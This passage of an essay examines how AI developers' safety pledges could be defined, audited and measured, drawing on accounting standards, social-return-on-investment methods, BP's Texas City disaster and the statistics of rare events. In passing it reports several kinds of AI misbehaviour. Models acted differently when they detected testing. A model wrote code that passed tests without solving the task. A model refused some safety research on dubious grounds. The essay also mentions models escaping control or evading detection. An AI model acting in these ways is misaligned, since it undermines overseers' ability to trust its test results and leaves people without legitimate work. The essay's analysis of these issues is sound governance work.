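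Deciding what counts toward a pledge is probably the hardest part. A developer that monitored all its research at the overhead OpenAI reports for its new monitoring would use about 20 units of monitoring for every 100 units of other research. That is nearly 17 per cent of the total, so if monitoring counted, the developer could meet a 10 per cent pledge without doing any safety research. Monitoring is still valuable, and a pledge that excluded it could give managers a reason to cut it. Reporting monitoring on a separate line makes such a cut visible.

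Many projects also serve two purposes. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell. If the developer has to register each project's purpose in advance, it cannot relabel commercial projects as safety work at the end of the year. It could still overstate a project's safety purpose when registering it, so the auditor would have to compare some of the entries with the work itself.

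The quarterly minimum stops a developer from doing no safety work until the autumn and then rushing through a great deal of it. Timing also matters because safety research has to produce knowledge before the dangerous capability arrives. In Gan's baseline model, moving compute from customers to safety, mostly early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial danger is lower. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts.

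It is realistic to ask for usage logs. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reported on a chart, published by OpenAI, showing that the chips it allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in the week after 7 August 2026, while its allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent. A company that can track chips by class of model should be able to track them by project. A record of the requests for chips that a company refused also matters, and would have done much to settle what happened to the Superalignment team.

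### Restating past figures

Even good definitions sometimes need to change, and companies that report greenhouse-gas emissions have a rule for this. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the most widely used standard, a company compares its emissions with those of a base year. If it changes how it calculates emissions or sells a factory, and this significantly affects the comparison, it must recalculate the base-year figure. Ordinary growth is not a reason to recalculate, because it changes how much the company actually emits.

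The same rule would work for safety compute. In this invented example, a developer decides in its second year that monitoring counts as safety work after all:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute, including monitoring | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Safety research | 60 | 72 |
| Monitoring | 50 | 60 |
| Safety share, old definition | 6% | 6% |
| Safety share, new definition | 11% | 11% |

A developer that left its first-year figure alone could report a rise from 6 to 11 per cent, although the share had not changed under either definition. Recalculating the first year removes this false improvement, but it should not change the verdict on an earlier promise. If the developer had promised 10 per cent under the old definition, it still missed its first-year target, even though the recalculated figure is 11 per cent. The draft therefore delays any change until the following year.

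### Scoring the White House commitments

When a company's promises have no such definitions, anyone who wants to check them has to write the criteria. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for eight commitments that 15 companies made to the White House in 2023 and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments cover areas such as testing, information sharing, security and research on social risks. The paper splits them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words, and then gives a more specific test for each. For example, a company got the point for empowering its trust and safety team if it identified such a team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or authority.

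Two of the researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every indicator, which made 480 decisions, and the whole group discussed any disagreements. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 76.7 and Microsoft with 73.3. Meta and Amazon each scored 66.7 per cent, and Apple came last with 13.3. The average was 53.3 per cent. (xAI had not signed.)

The two scorers agreed on 75.6 per cent of the decisions, a direct measure of how reliable the criteria were. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but companies earned slightly more than half of the points, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would have agreed about half the time. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the commitments. A financial auditor would struggle to defend criteria on which she and a colleague initially disagreed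 about a quarter of the time.

The scores also measure something narrower than compliance, because Wang and colleagues used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and most of the commitments did not require publication. A company that protected its model weights carefully but published nothing about it would score zero. Eleven companies, including Meta, scored zero on weight security. The paper gives the average for weight security as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another, and the individual scores it describes fit the lower figure. Other scores may overstate what companies did. Most got full marks for watermarking audio and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection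 of some abuse.

The researchers recommend that future commitments specify a goal and the evidence that would show it had been met, suit the kind of company making them, and allow the public to verify them. They also suggest that companies report after six months on what they did and whether they would have done it anyway. Governments and companies had another chance to apply this advice when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a new set of voluntary commitments on 29 September 2026, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

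### Goals that a company marks itself

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap has several features that the White House commitments lacked. It gives each current goal a target date and keeps a dated log of changes (Anthropic, 2026). It also keeps the original wording of old goals in an archive, *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026), where readers can compare what the company planned with what it later reported.

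One of Anthropic's goals included a test of whether it had been met. The company runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find ways past its safeguards. By 1 January 2027, it wanted an internal method at least as good as all the bounty's participants together at getting past its safeguards on chemical and biological weapons. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had built an automated system and compared it with the best human submissions on eight questions and three generations of safeguards. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. The result is impressive, and the company published enough detail for an auditor to know what to check. She might ask why the comparison covered only biological weapons when the goal also mentioned chemical ones.

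Other goals leave more to judgement. Anthropic planned to build a small prototype of its systems under extreme security, including physical controls. The first phase was an inventory of components and a cost analysis. Anthropic moved the deadline for this phase from May to September 2026 to put the resources into more urgent security work. It then marked the project complete, saying it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" but had not focused on the physical controls. The explanation is candid and the change of priorities may well have been right, but an auditor working from the original wording would still have had to report an exception.

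Anthropic had a goal, due on 1 October 2026, for keeping its Claude models in line with their published constitution, a document describing how they should behave. It retired the goal on 19 October. The company had done much of the work but had tested its arguments for the models' safety less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped routinely running a promised check of training data, because it found nothing that existing reviews had missed. None of the five goals in the archive has the status "missed". Under a neutral marking scheme, this one would probably have been rated "partly met".

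Dates cause smaller problems. A set of policy proposals was due on 1 July, and Anthropic recorded that it had finished them "by July 8th", which doesn't show whether they were on time. A current security goal calls for "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by July 2027, without giving a number. Anthropic also removes some details from the public version to protect its intellectual property and avoid helping attackers. Its board and full-time staff can see everything. An auditor could too if she agreed to confidentiality, but her readers would not know exactly what she had checked.

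In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic calls these goals "not hard commitments". Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that even the policy's official commitments leave Anthropic to decide what counts as a good argument for safety. His complaint applies less to the roadmap than to the rest of the policy, because outsiders can compare a dated goal's original wording with the result and dispute the grade Anthropic gives itself.

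### Obsolescence and literal compliance

Developers can reasonably object that AI changes quickly, so a precise commitment may soon require the wrong thing. Anthropic's abandoned target for protecting model weights against theft by states is a fair example. The company says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has become dangerous or which safeguards will be enough.

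The objection is much stronger for technical safeguards than for resources. A developer that doesn't know which safety research will work can still decide how much compute to set aside for it. Gan tested this in his model by making the developer fix a constant share before it knew how well the safety research would work. The developer lost little by committing early, except where safety work also advanced capabilities. Many projects do both, so this exception is another reason to define safety work narrowly. A developer that doesn't know the right safeguard can instead specify when it will decide, who will review the decision and what it will publish.

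A developer can also tie a safety commitment to a condition. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) proposes that developers give a quarter of their compute to safety once models score 205 on the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index, and larger shares after that. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25 per cent comes from a loose comparison with what nuclear plants spend on safety, so there is little reason to prefer it to 15 or 40. But a capability score keeps pace with the technology better than a calendar date does. The developer would have to say in advance what happens if Epoch changes how it calculates the index.

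Exact promises can also encourage companies to do only what the wording requires. xAI set its honesty limit at 50 per cent and later released a model that scored 49. A 10 per cent minimum for safety compute could become the most that anyone asks for, and a team short of its target in December might run useless experiments to reach it. Vague wording doesn't prevent this behaviour. If xAI had promised only that its models would be "acceptably honest", it could have released the same model, and nobody could have seen how close it came to the limit. With an exact promise, critics can at least see when a company is doing the minimum, and limiting each term to one year gives them and the company a regular occasion to argue for a better number.

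## Choosing whether to count effort, activity or results

A developer could use 10 per cent of its research compute for safety every quarter and still make nothing safer, because compute is only an input to the research. Impact measurement places inputs at the start of a chain that ends with the benefit to society. Figures from later in the chain are more useful to the public but harder to produce and check.

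### From inputs to impact

For the bakery that trains unemployed people, the inputs are money, ovens and the trainers' time, and the activities are the lessons and shifts. The outputs, outcomes and impact that Clark and her colleagues defined come after these. For a developer worried about biological weapons, the inputs are similarly staff and chips, and the activities are testers' attempts to get forbidden help from a model. The output might be a filter that blocks such requests. The outcome would be that fewer people get dangerous help, and the impact would be the attacks the filter prevented.

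Practitioners of social return on investment calculate impact by making deductions from the outcome. They deduct for "deadweight", the part of the outcome that would have happened anyway, and for "attribution", the part that other people contributed. They also deduct for "displacement", which is a benefit that came at somebody else's expense or a harm that only moved elsewhere.

Suppose that 60 of the bakery's 100 trainees have jobs a year later and that, judging by a comparison group, 20 would have found work without the course. That leaves 40 jobs. If a local college taught the trainees to read and deserves a quarter of the credit, the bakery's share falls to 30. If one in five of those 30 took a job that another unemployed person would otherwise have got, the impact is 24 jobs. The bakery can truthfully say that 60 of its trainees are in work, but that figure is two and a half times its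 impact.

For AI safety, displacement may be the most important of the three deductions. Someone who cannot get help with a weapon from one company's model can try a rival's, or download a model that has no filter. If half of the people whom the filter turns away get the same help elsewhere, the developer has prevented only half as much harm as it would estimate from its own logs. Attribution matters most in politics, where no one has a good method for dividing the credit for a law. Amodei lists California's SB 53 among the things Anthropic did for safety, but in the same reply, which Mowshowitz reprints, he says that "there were a lot of stakeholders" in the bill.

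Anthropic's first Risk Report begins to address the counterfactual by limiting the benefits it discusses to those "beyond those of the industry as a whole". This is the right baseline, but most of the evidence comes from early in the chain that leads from effort to results. For example, charities get discounts of 70 to 75 per cent, and more than 10,000 scientists used certain research connectors in 28 days. Anthropic also says that other organisations now widely use some of its methods for assessing and improving models' behaviour. That would be an outcome, and the reverse of displacement, because a safeguard that rivals copy does more good than its inventor's own logs record. The company concludes that its work so far passes "a societal cost-benefit test", but adds that its effect in speeding up the whole industry is hard to analyse. That effect could be the largest harm to weigh against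 the benefits.

The main attempt to give investors common units is IRIS+, a free catalogue of indicators run by the Global Impact Investing Network, an association of impact investors. It holds hundreds of standard definitions, such as the number of clients served, and groups them into core sets by goal. Two lenders that use its definition of a client can count their clients in the same way. Many of the indicators count outputs, because companies can record those themselves. The network also asks investors to consider how much of a change they contributed, but the catalogue cannot supply the comparison group needed to estimate this. An equivalent for AI would need agreed definitions of terms such as "successful jailbreak" or "serious incident". These would settle many arguments about wording, but they would not show what impact a developer's commitments had.

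### Anthropic's Public Benefit Report

Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is the fullest attempt by a leading AI developer to report its return to society, and the company intends to repeat it every year. In the foreword, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, says the company has made significant progress towards its charter but that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith".

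The report has five pillars, and the web page that goes with it, Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report*, gives the goal of each. The first is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved", so that developers can build and release powerful AI without severe, irreversible harm. The second is that developers everywhere follow safe practices, with laws to enforce them. The third is that democracies lead in AI and use it to serve the public and promote peace. The last two, both about wealth, are that AI brings unprecedented growth that lets every person pursue a good life, and that its benefits reach people everywhere.

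All five goals are ambitious outcomes, and they differ in how well they would meet the tests accountants apply to criteria. It would be hard to object to avoiding irreversible harm, but whether a lead for democracies benefits humanity depends on the reader's politics, so an auditor would have trouble calling that goal a neutral criterion.

Two pages of commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust follow the five pillars. Anthropic describes the Trust as an independent body that holds the company to its mission. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic, and they are well placed to comment because they see the unredacted version of its safety roadmap. But the Trust also elects a majority of Anthropic's directors (Gadinis, 2026). An accountant who chose a company's directors could not act as its auditor, so the commentary is better read as the view of the company's own overseers than as assurance.

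The foreword contains many of the report's most striking claims. They sit at different points on the chain:

| Claim | Place on the chain | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic asked 81,000 users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI | Activity | The questions and how Anthropic chose the people, if it shares them |
| Claude designed new protein binders, small proteins that latch onto a target | Output | Another laboratory could make the proteins and test them |
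| Security teams used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious software flaws | Output | A sample of the flaws, against software makers' records |
| Dashboards built with Claude flagged 25,000 pneumonia cases in Burkina Faso | Output | The clinic registers, with permission from the aid group involved |
| The World Health Organization's Africa office writes its Ebola report in under an hour, down from up to a day | Outcome, for the office's staff | The office's own records of drafting time |
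| A worker in Colombia cooked with their mother instead of finishing tasks | Outcome, for one person | Very little |

An outsider with some cooperation could check most of these claims, and there is no reason to doubt them. But each measures something far from the benefit a reader will have in mind. The flaws that were found may not have been repaired. According to the foreword, defenders found them before attackers could exploit them, which would be hard to establish for 33,000 cases. An auditor would also want to know how many of them other tools would have found in the same month. The Ebola comparison sets "under an hour" against "up to a full day", the longest time the old method took. If the old method usually took three hours, the saving is much smaller. The drafting time also doesn't show whether fewer people caught Ebola.

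The work in Burkina Faso shows how an output can become an outcome. The dashboards recorded over 6,000 women who received prenatal care and 1,762 whose births a health worker attended. That is fewer than three in ten, although some of the 6,000 may still have been pregnant when the team counted. According to the foreword, the team is investigating the gap and trying to close it. If next year's report gives both figures for the same clinics, readers can see whether anything changed.

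Most of these examples are about the good that AI can do, and only the software flaws have much to do with safety. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is more relevant to safety commitments, though it too stays near the start of the chain. On 2 April 2026 the company marked two goals complete. The first was to launch "moonshot" research projects, and it had chosen two and begun work. The second was to produce a comprehensive internal report on how changes to its data-retention rules could improve its safeguards, which staff finished and sent to the company's leaders. Anthropic did what it had promised in both cases, but it had promised an activity and an output, and an outsider can't tell from either whether the safeguards got better.

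OpenAI's public statements also report mainly inputs and outputs. When it became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI said that its foundation would start with a $25 billion commitment to health and to making society more resilient to AI, which is an input. The reports it publishes with its major models are more closely related to safety, but their test scores are outputs because they describe how a model behaved in tests, not what happened after its release.

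### Effort, results and control

In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026), Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, criticizes the company's disclosures about public benefit for describing "effort rather than results". He wants Anthropic to publish a "Public Risk Statement" alongside its share prospectus, about the risks to everyone other than investors. The statement would cover who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

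Judging by the foreword, it is a little harsh to say that the claims describe only effort, since finding 33,000 flaws is more than that. But Chakravorti is right that they seldom cover results. He also identifies a bigger gap, because a return to society should be counted net of harm. A bakery that found jobs for 24 people but injured 10 of them in its kitchen would have to report the injuries too.

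However, his own evidence has an attribution problem. With Oxfam he has built a register of 103 AI risks, and he suggests checking the prospectus against it. His examples include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and a content moderator in Kenya who had the traumatic job of labelling toxic text. Anthropic caused neither harm. The Dutch case involved a government's algorithm, and the article he cites on Kenya is about work for OpenAI. The limits on how much of AI's good a developer can take credit for should also apply to the harm it answers for, so a Public Risk Statement would need the same three deductions as a report on benefits.

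Daniela Amodei writes that Anthropic has "direct control over outcomes" in some areas, but in others will succeed only by working with other people, organisations and governments. The second pillar belongs to the latter group, because Anthropic cannot make its rivals adopt safe practices or make a legislature pass a law. The distinction is fair, and managers in any social enterprise would recognise it. A company controls its budget almost completely, its outputs fairly well and its outcomes only in part. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, outcomes are a noisy measure of the company's effort, and rewarding a noisy measure is expensive.

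This gives every company a respectable and convenient reason to report effort. Anthropic could address this by naming the outcomes it thinks it controls and accepting a target for those. It could then report the other outcomes without targets and name the parties they depend on. Experts cited in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) say the company's governance leaves it wide leeway over how to measure its benefit to society. With that leeway, a company can report an outcome in the years when the outcome is good and an input in other years.

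Inputs have some value as evidence. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic commits 5 per cent of its shares to a new fund, if stockholders approve, and says its board may add 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline. The transfer benefits nobody outside the company until the fund spends something, but it is costly, an accountant can verify it exactly, and it is hard to reverse quietly. Most claims about outcomes lack these strengths. According to the same page, Anthropic keeps safety research in the company rather than the fund because the research has commercial value as well as public benefit. An auditor who wanted to count spending on safety as a gift to the public would have to deduct the commercial part.

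Outsiders can also examine a company's published research without its help. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reviews the published technical safety work of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and analyses which kinds of research the companies have an incentive to do. Such a review can reveal neglected subjects, but it misses whatever the companies keep private. That could be a good deal, since Anthropic says it publishes "the majority" of its longer-term safety research. Counting papers would also give equal weight to a paper that changed how every developer trains its models and one that nobody used.

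### When the result is something that does not happen

The advice to measure as far along the chain from effort to results as possible fails for the dangers that matter most in safety frameworks. A developer wants no one to use its model to start an epidemic, and no model to escape control and do lasting damage. The absence of these events doesn't show that the developer's precautions worked, because a developer that did nothing could also be lucky enough to avoid them.

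A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that a developer is safe. If one developer has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 5 per cent chance, the first has a 95 per cent chance of a clean record over five years and the second has a 77 per cent chance. Both will usually have clean records, although the second is five times as dangerous. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the yearly risk is below 1 per cent, an observer would need almost 300 years without a catastrophe, and the technology would have to stay the same throughout. There is also no comparison group, because nobody can observe the same world without the safeguards.

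This applies only to rare events. If a model misleads one user in a thousand, a developer with millions of users can measure the rate in an afternoon and see whether a new safeguard lowers it. Developers may therefore be tempted to use common, minor harms as a proxy for rare, terrible ones, and the oil industry tried something very similar.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a tall distillation tower after maintenance. They overfilled it while a gauge gave a false reading and a separate high-level alarm failed to go off. Hot, flammable liquid flowed into an old drum with a stack open to the air, erupted from the top of the stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded. The blast killed 15 people working in and around nearby trailers and injured 180 others.

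In 2004 the refinery's injury rate was the lowest in the site's history, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated the explosion, even though accidents killed three workers that year. An independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker concluded in 2007 that BP had taken improving injury rates as a sign that its refineries were controlling the risk of fires and explosions. Injury rates at a refinery mostly reflect falls, cuts and sprains, which a company can reduce with handrails, gloves and reminders, but those measures don't stop a tower from overflowing.

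The warnings were in figures that managers were not watching. In most of the tower's startups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen too high. The drum had released flammable vapour several times since 1994. Nobody was hurt on those occasions, so they did not affect the injury rate, and BP did not investigate the abnormal startups as near misses.

The Chemical Safety Board asked the industry to agree on better measures. The American Petroleum Institute published them in 2010 as Recommended Practice 754, which sorts events and conditions into four tiers. The upper tiers are lagging indicators, which record harm after it has happened. The lower ones are leading indicators, which record weaknesses that could cause harm later. AI developers could sort their own events in much the same way:

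| Tier | At a refinery | A possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A large release of dangerous material, or a release that kills someone | A model breaks into another company's systems, or gives real help with a serious attack |
| 2 | A smaller release | A model gets out of its test environment and does little damage |
| 3 | A relief valve opens, or the plant goes beyond a safe operating limit | One safeguard fails and another stops the harm |
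| 4 | Overdue inspections, gaps in training | Dangerous-capability tests still unfinished at release, or use that nobody monitors |

Companies are meant to publish figures for the top two tiers and use the others mainly inside the plant. This makes statistical sense because Tier 3 events are far more common than explosions, so a refinery can learn from them every month.

In AI, a record without incidents is still some evidence of safety. Anthropic's first Risk Report notes that the company and outside researchers had looked for dangerous goals in Claude Opus 4.5 and similar models, and had seen no incident suggesting a viable attempt at the kinds of sabotage that worry the company. Anthropic takes "partial reassurance" from this about the next model. BP's managers made a similar inference, but Anthropic is more careful. It concedes that the record alone cannot rule out models that consistently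 evade detection, and it relies on other evidence to judge this unlikely.

A leading indicator, such as the number of overdue inspections, measures an activity or an output, so the auditor needs evidence that it predicts the outcome. Anthropic offers some evidence for its own pre-release tests. It reports that the minor problems it saw in public use, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7 writing code that passed particular tests without solving the task, had generally shown up in those tests. The closest thing to an exception it knew of was Claude Opus 4.5's tendency to refuse some safety research on dubious grounds, which the UK's AI Security Institute found, also before release. An auditor could turn this into a figure by listing every problem that came to light after release and calculating the share that earlier tests had found. A high share would support the tests as predictors of ordinary faults,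 but would be weaker support for them as predictors of a catastrophe, which may have different causes. BP's mistake was to treat evidence about ordinary faults as evidence about catastrophes.

Counts of near misses have another weakness, because they include only those that somebody notices and reports. Suppose a developer monitors half of its models' use and finds 10 near misses. The next year it monitors 90 per cent and finds 15. The count has gone up by half, but if the unmonitored use was similar, the true number fell from about 20 to about 17. Judging developers by the raw count would therefore reward them for monitoring less. So a developer has to report the percentage of use it monitors beside the count. Anthropic's first Risk Report says that automated monitoring covers "a large majority" of its staff's use of Claude Code, its programming tool, which could mean 70 per cent or 99.

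Even with good definitions, the people who find a failure often have reasons to keep it quiet. Gadinis lists scandals, from Equity Funding in 1973 to the crypto exchange FTX in 2022, in which insiders knew about the problems long before outsiders did. He thinks monitoring is the weakest part of Anthropic's system, and cites the company's warning to investors that its monitoring does not cover every deployment.

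### Safety scores that rise with capability

Developers already have hundreds of safety benchmark scores that look like leading indicators. A safety benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks used to score a model on honesty, fairness, resistance to misuse and so on. In the 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues, led by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, asked whether these scores measured safety at all. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

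The researchers first collected the results of several dozen language models on ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted average of the tests that best separates the models from one another, and took each model's score on this average as its general capability. They then calculated the correlation between these scores and the models' results on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 would mean that the benchmark ranks the models in exactly the order of their capability, and 0 would mean that the two rankings are unrelated.

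Many of the safety tests correlated strongly with general capability. The correlation was about 0.8 for ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, and for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. A developer could have improved its score on either by training a bigger model, without doing any safety work. The choice of formula could matter as much as the choice of subject. Ren and colleagues looked at two measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, which also rewards accuracy itself, had a correlation with capability above 0.9. The other, which measures only the mismatch, had a correlation of about 0.2. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, the correlation was negative, meaning that more capable models were more dangerous.

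In the language of impact measurement, the study was a test for deadweight. Suppose a developer's new model scores 72 on a safety benchmark and its old one scored 60. If other models of the same capability, made with no special effort on safety, score 70, then the developer's safety work accounts for only 2 of the 12 points, and the developer cannot offer all 12 as evidence that it kept a promise to work on safety. Users still benefit from the other 10, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better for them whatever the cause, and Ren and colleagues did not show that the benchmarks were worthless.

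The researchers recommended that anyone who proposes a safety benchmark should report its correlation with capability. Some of them followed this advice in 2025 when, with colleagues at Scale AI, they released MASK, the honesty test that xAI later used for its release limit. MASK first asks neutral questions to establish what a model believes. It then pressures the model to say something else, and counts a lie only if the model contradicts its own belief. This separates honesty from knowledge, and larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest. xAI's limit may have been far too lenient, but it at least applied to something that does not improve by itself as models grow.

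According to Gadinis, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models have behaved differently when they detected that someone was testing them. This problem has arisen with the models of 2026, and the 2024 study did not examine it. A model that is honest only when it recognises a test would do well on MASK, and the correlation with capability would not reveal this.

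## Putting a money value on safety

Honesty scores, jailbreak rates and counts of near misses come in different units, so a developer can't add them up or compare them with the cost of its safety work. Social enterprises have the same problem with jobs, health and friendships. Social return on investment (SROI) deals with it by converting every outcome into money.

### The calculation for a training enterprise

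A British government manual, the Cabinet Office's *A guide to Social Return on Investment*, sets out the method. The analyst counts each outcome and multiplies it by a financial proxy, an estimate of what one unit is worth to the people it affects. She deducts deadweight, the credit due to others and any displacement, then divides by the money invested. For one year, with no displacement:

SROI = number of outcomes × value of each × (1 − deadweight) × (1 − share due to others) ÷ investment

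Suppose a training enterprise spends $100,000 and places 40 people in jobs, and an analyst values each placement at $8,000. She gives the enterprise 60 per cent of the credit for placing those who would not have found work anyway.

| Step | If 30% would have found work anyway | If 50% would have |
|---|---|---|
| 40 placements at $8,000 | $320,000 | $320,000 |
| After deadweight | $224,000 | $160,000 |
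| 60% credited to the enterprise | $134,400 | $96,000 |
| Return per dollar spent | 1.34 | 0.96 |

The enterprise goes from creating value to destroying it, although the 40 people have the same jobs in both columns. The guide therefore recommends a sensitivity test to find how far each estimate would have to move for the ratio to fall to 1. Here deadweight would have to reach 48 per cent, or the value of a placement would have to drop to about $5,950. In the guide's own example, a lunch club for elderly people returns £1.93 for every £1. Its largest benefit is fewer falls, and the club assumed that others deserved 5 per cent of the credit for that. The ratio would fall to 1 only if their share were 53 per cent, so the result is fairly robust.

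Analysts also have to show where the $8,000 comes from. The guide lets them ask people what they would pay, infer a value from market prices, or use the cost of something similar, such as gym membership as a proxy for better health. They can assign these values even when nobody pays anything, but the guide warns against treating them as savings. Housing a prisoner costs about £40,000 a year, yet keeping 100 people out of prison saves less than £4 million, because the prison's fixed costs remain.

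How long the benefit lasts can matter even more. If a placement is worth $8,000 a year for three years, the analyst reduces the value of the later years to allow for the effect fading ("drop-off") and discounts all three to today's money. With 30 per cent deadweight, a drop-off of 25 per cent a year and the guide's discount rate of 3.5 per cent, the ratio rises to 2.92. An enterprise can therefore raise its ratio without improving its training, by claiming that the benefit lasts longer.

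### The same method for a catastrophe

For safety spending, the outcome is a smaller chance of disaster, and its value is the reduction in probability multiplied by the loss. Suppose that a developer spends $1 billion on precautions against an event that would cost the world $1 trillion:

| Assumed reduction in probability | Expected loss avoided | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion | 10 |
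| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | 0.1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | 0.01 |

The arithmetic is no harder than for the trainees, but the inputs are much worse. The training enterprise can phone its former trainees and find a comparison group, which might place deadweight between 30 and 50 per cent. The developer cannot run a similar survey, and it could defend any row of this table without contradicting a known fact. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report gives its probabilities in words, so readers would have to supply their own numbers to use the formula.

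The size of the loss is also a guess. Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion when he weighed the risk that a particle accelerator might destroy the world. He valued each life at $50,000, based on what people pay to avoid very unlikely deaths. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) objects that $35,000 would have been just as defensible, which would take $180 trillion off the total. It also notes that workers' choices suggest a value of around $5 million per life, a hundred times Posner's.

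In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones (2025) starts from the value of about $10 million that American regulators place on a life. At that value, the $1 trillion in the table is equivalent to 100,000 deaths, far fewer than Covid-19 caused in the United States. Avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head. In Jones's baseline model, optimal spending on reducing the risk from AI is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for a decade, even if nobody cares about future generations.

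That figure depends heavily on how well the spending works. Jones assumes that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the risk that money can remove, but nobody has measured such an effect. If the spending were a fifth as effective, the best amount to spend would be zero. He ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The best amount averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs. Jones acknowledges that the inputs are uncertain, and he may well be right that the world spends too little. But a developer couldn't use his model to show that its own $1 billion was well spent.

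### Thirty thousand trials without an event

Testing can set an upper limit on some probabilities. If an event has probability *p* in each trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the death rate is below 3 per cent.

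To support a claim that an event's rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without an event. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, about one in twenty runs of that length would still be clean. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for AI assurance, gives looser limits of 1 in 10, which needs 29 clean trials, and 1 in 1,000, which needs 2,995. It requires evaluators to choose the limit before the test, based on how much risk is tolerable, so that they can't choose one to fit the results.

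Even a product with millions of users does not easily reach thirty thousand, because their conversations are not independent trials of a catastrophe. Every copy of a model has the same weights and the same flaws. Ten thousand conversations about taxes reveal almost nothing about how the model would respond to a skilled attacker. If one attacker publishes a working jailbreak, hundreds of failures may follow at about the same time, after a long record with none.

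The trials must also resemble future use. Developers replace their models every few months, and attackers change their methods in response to the safeguards. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for determining when a developer has tested enough. It works only if the developer draws its test tasks from the population of tasks the model will meet after release, or knows exactly how the two differ. Even if the tasks were identical, test results would not be a reliable guide to later behaviour if the model behaved differently when it recognised a test.

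Li and colleagues also show how many trials are needed when some of them fail. They took about 5,000 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software, and asked how likely the next session was to contain a kind of failure nobody had yet seen. Their method needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that the chance was below 10 per cent. The rule of three would need 29, but only if no failures appeared, and these agents kept failing in new ways. The true chance of a new kind of failure began at about 15 per cent and fell slowly. Somebody also had to judge whether each session had failed. Using a cheaper AI judge for part of that work cut the number of reliable labels needed to 896, but raised the number of sessions to 8,943.

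Even a very low failure rate per conversation can be far too high when a product is widely used. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a product with a million conversations a day would produce 100 failures daily. To keep the chance of a catastrophe below 1 per cent a year over a billion conversations, the rate would have to be about 1 in 100 billion. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take 300 billion conversations without a catastrophe. The expected-loss formula needs a bound on the expected cost of unseen failures, but Li and colleagues concede that no sampling method can provide one if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited harm.

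The rule of three is still useful for narrower claims. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a reliability claim is meaningful only with a defined failure, defined operating conditions and documented evidence. A developer could meet those requirements for a filter by defining a class of forbidden requests, drawing 30,000 of them at random, and counting how many get through. An auditor could repeat the test to learn how the filter handles those requests, but she would need some other reason to think that attackers would send similar ones.

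### Harvard's impact-weighted accounts

The Impact-Weighted Accounts Project, which began at Harvard Business School in 2019, was the most ambitious attempt to put money values on companies' social effects. It aimed to prove that such accounting was "both feasible and valuable", according to the Skoll Centre's *Re-evaluating Investment Risk & Return*. Its leading advocates were the financier Sir Ronald Cohen and the Harvard professor George Serafeim. The basic method is to multiply a physical quantity, such as tonnes of emissions, by a money value per unit and set the result beside the company's profit.

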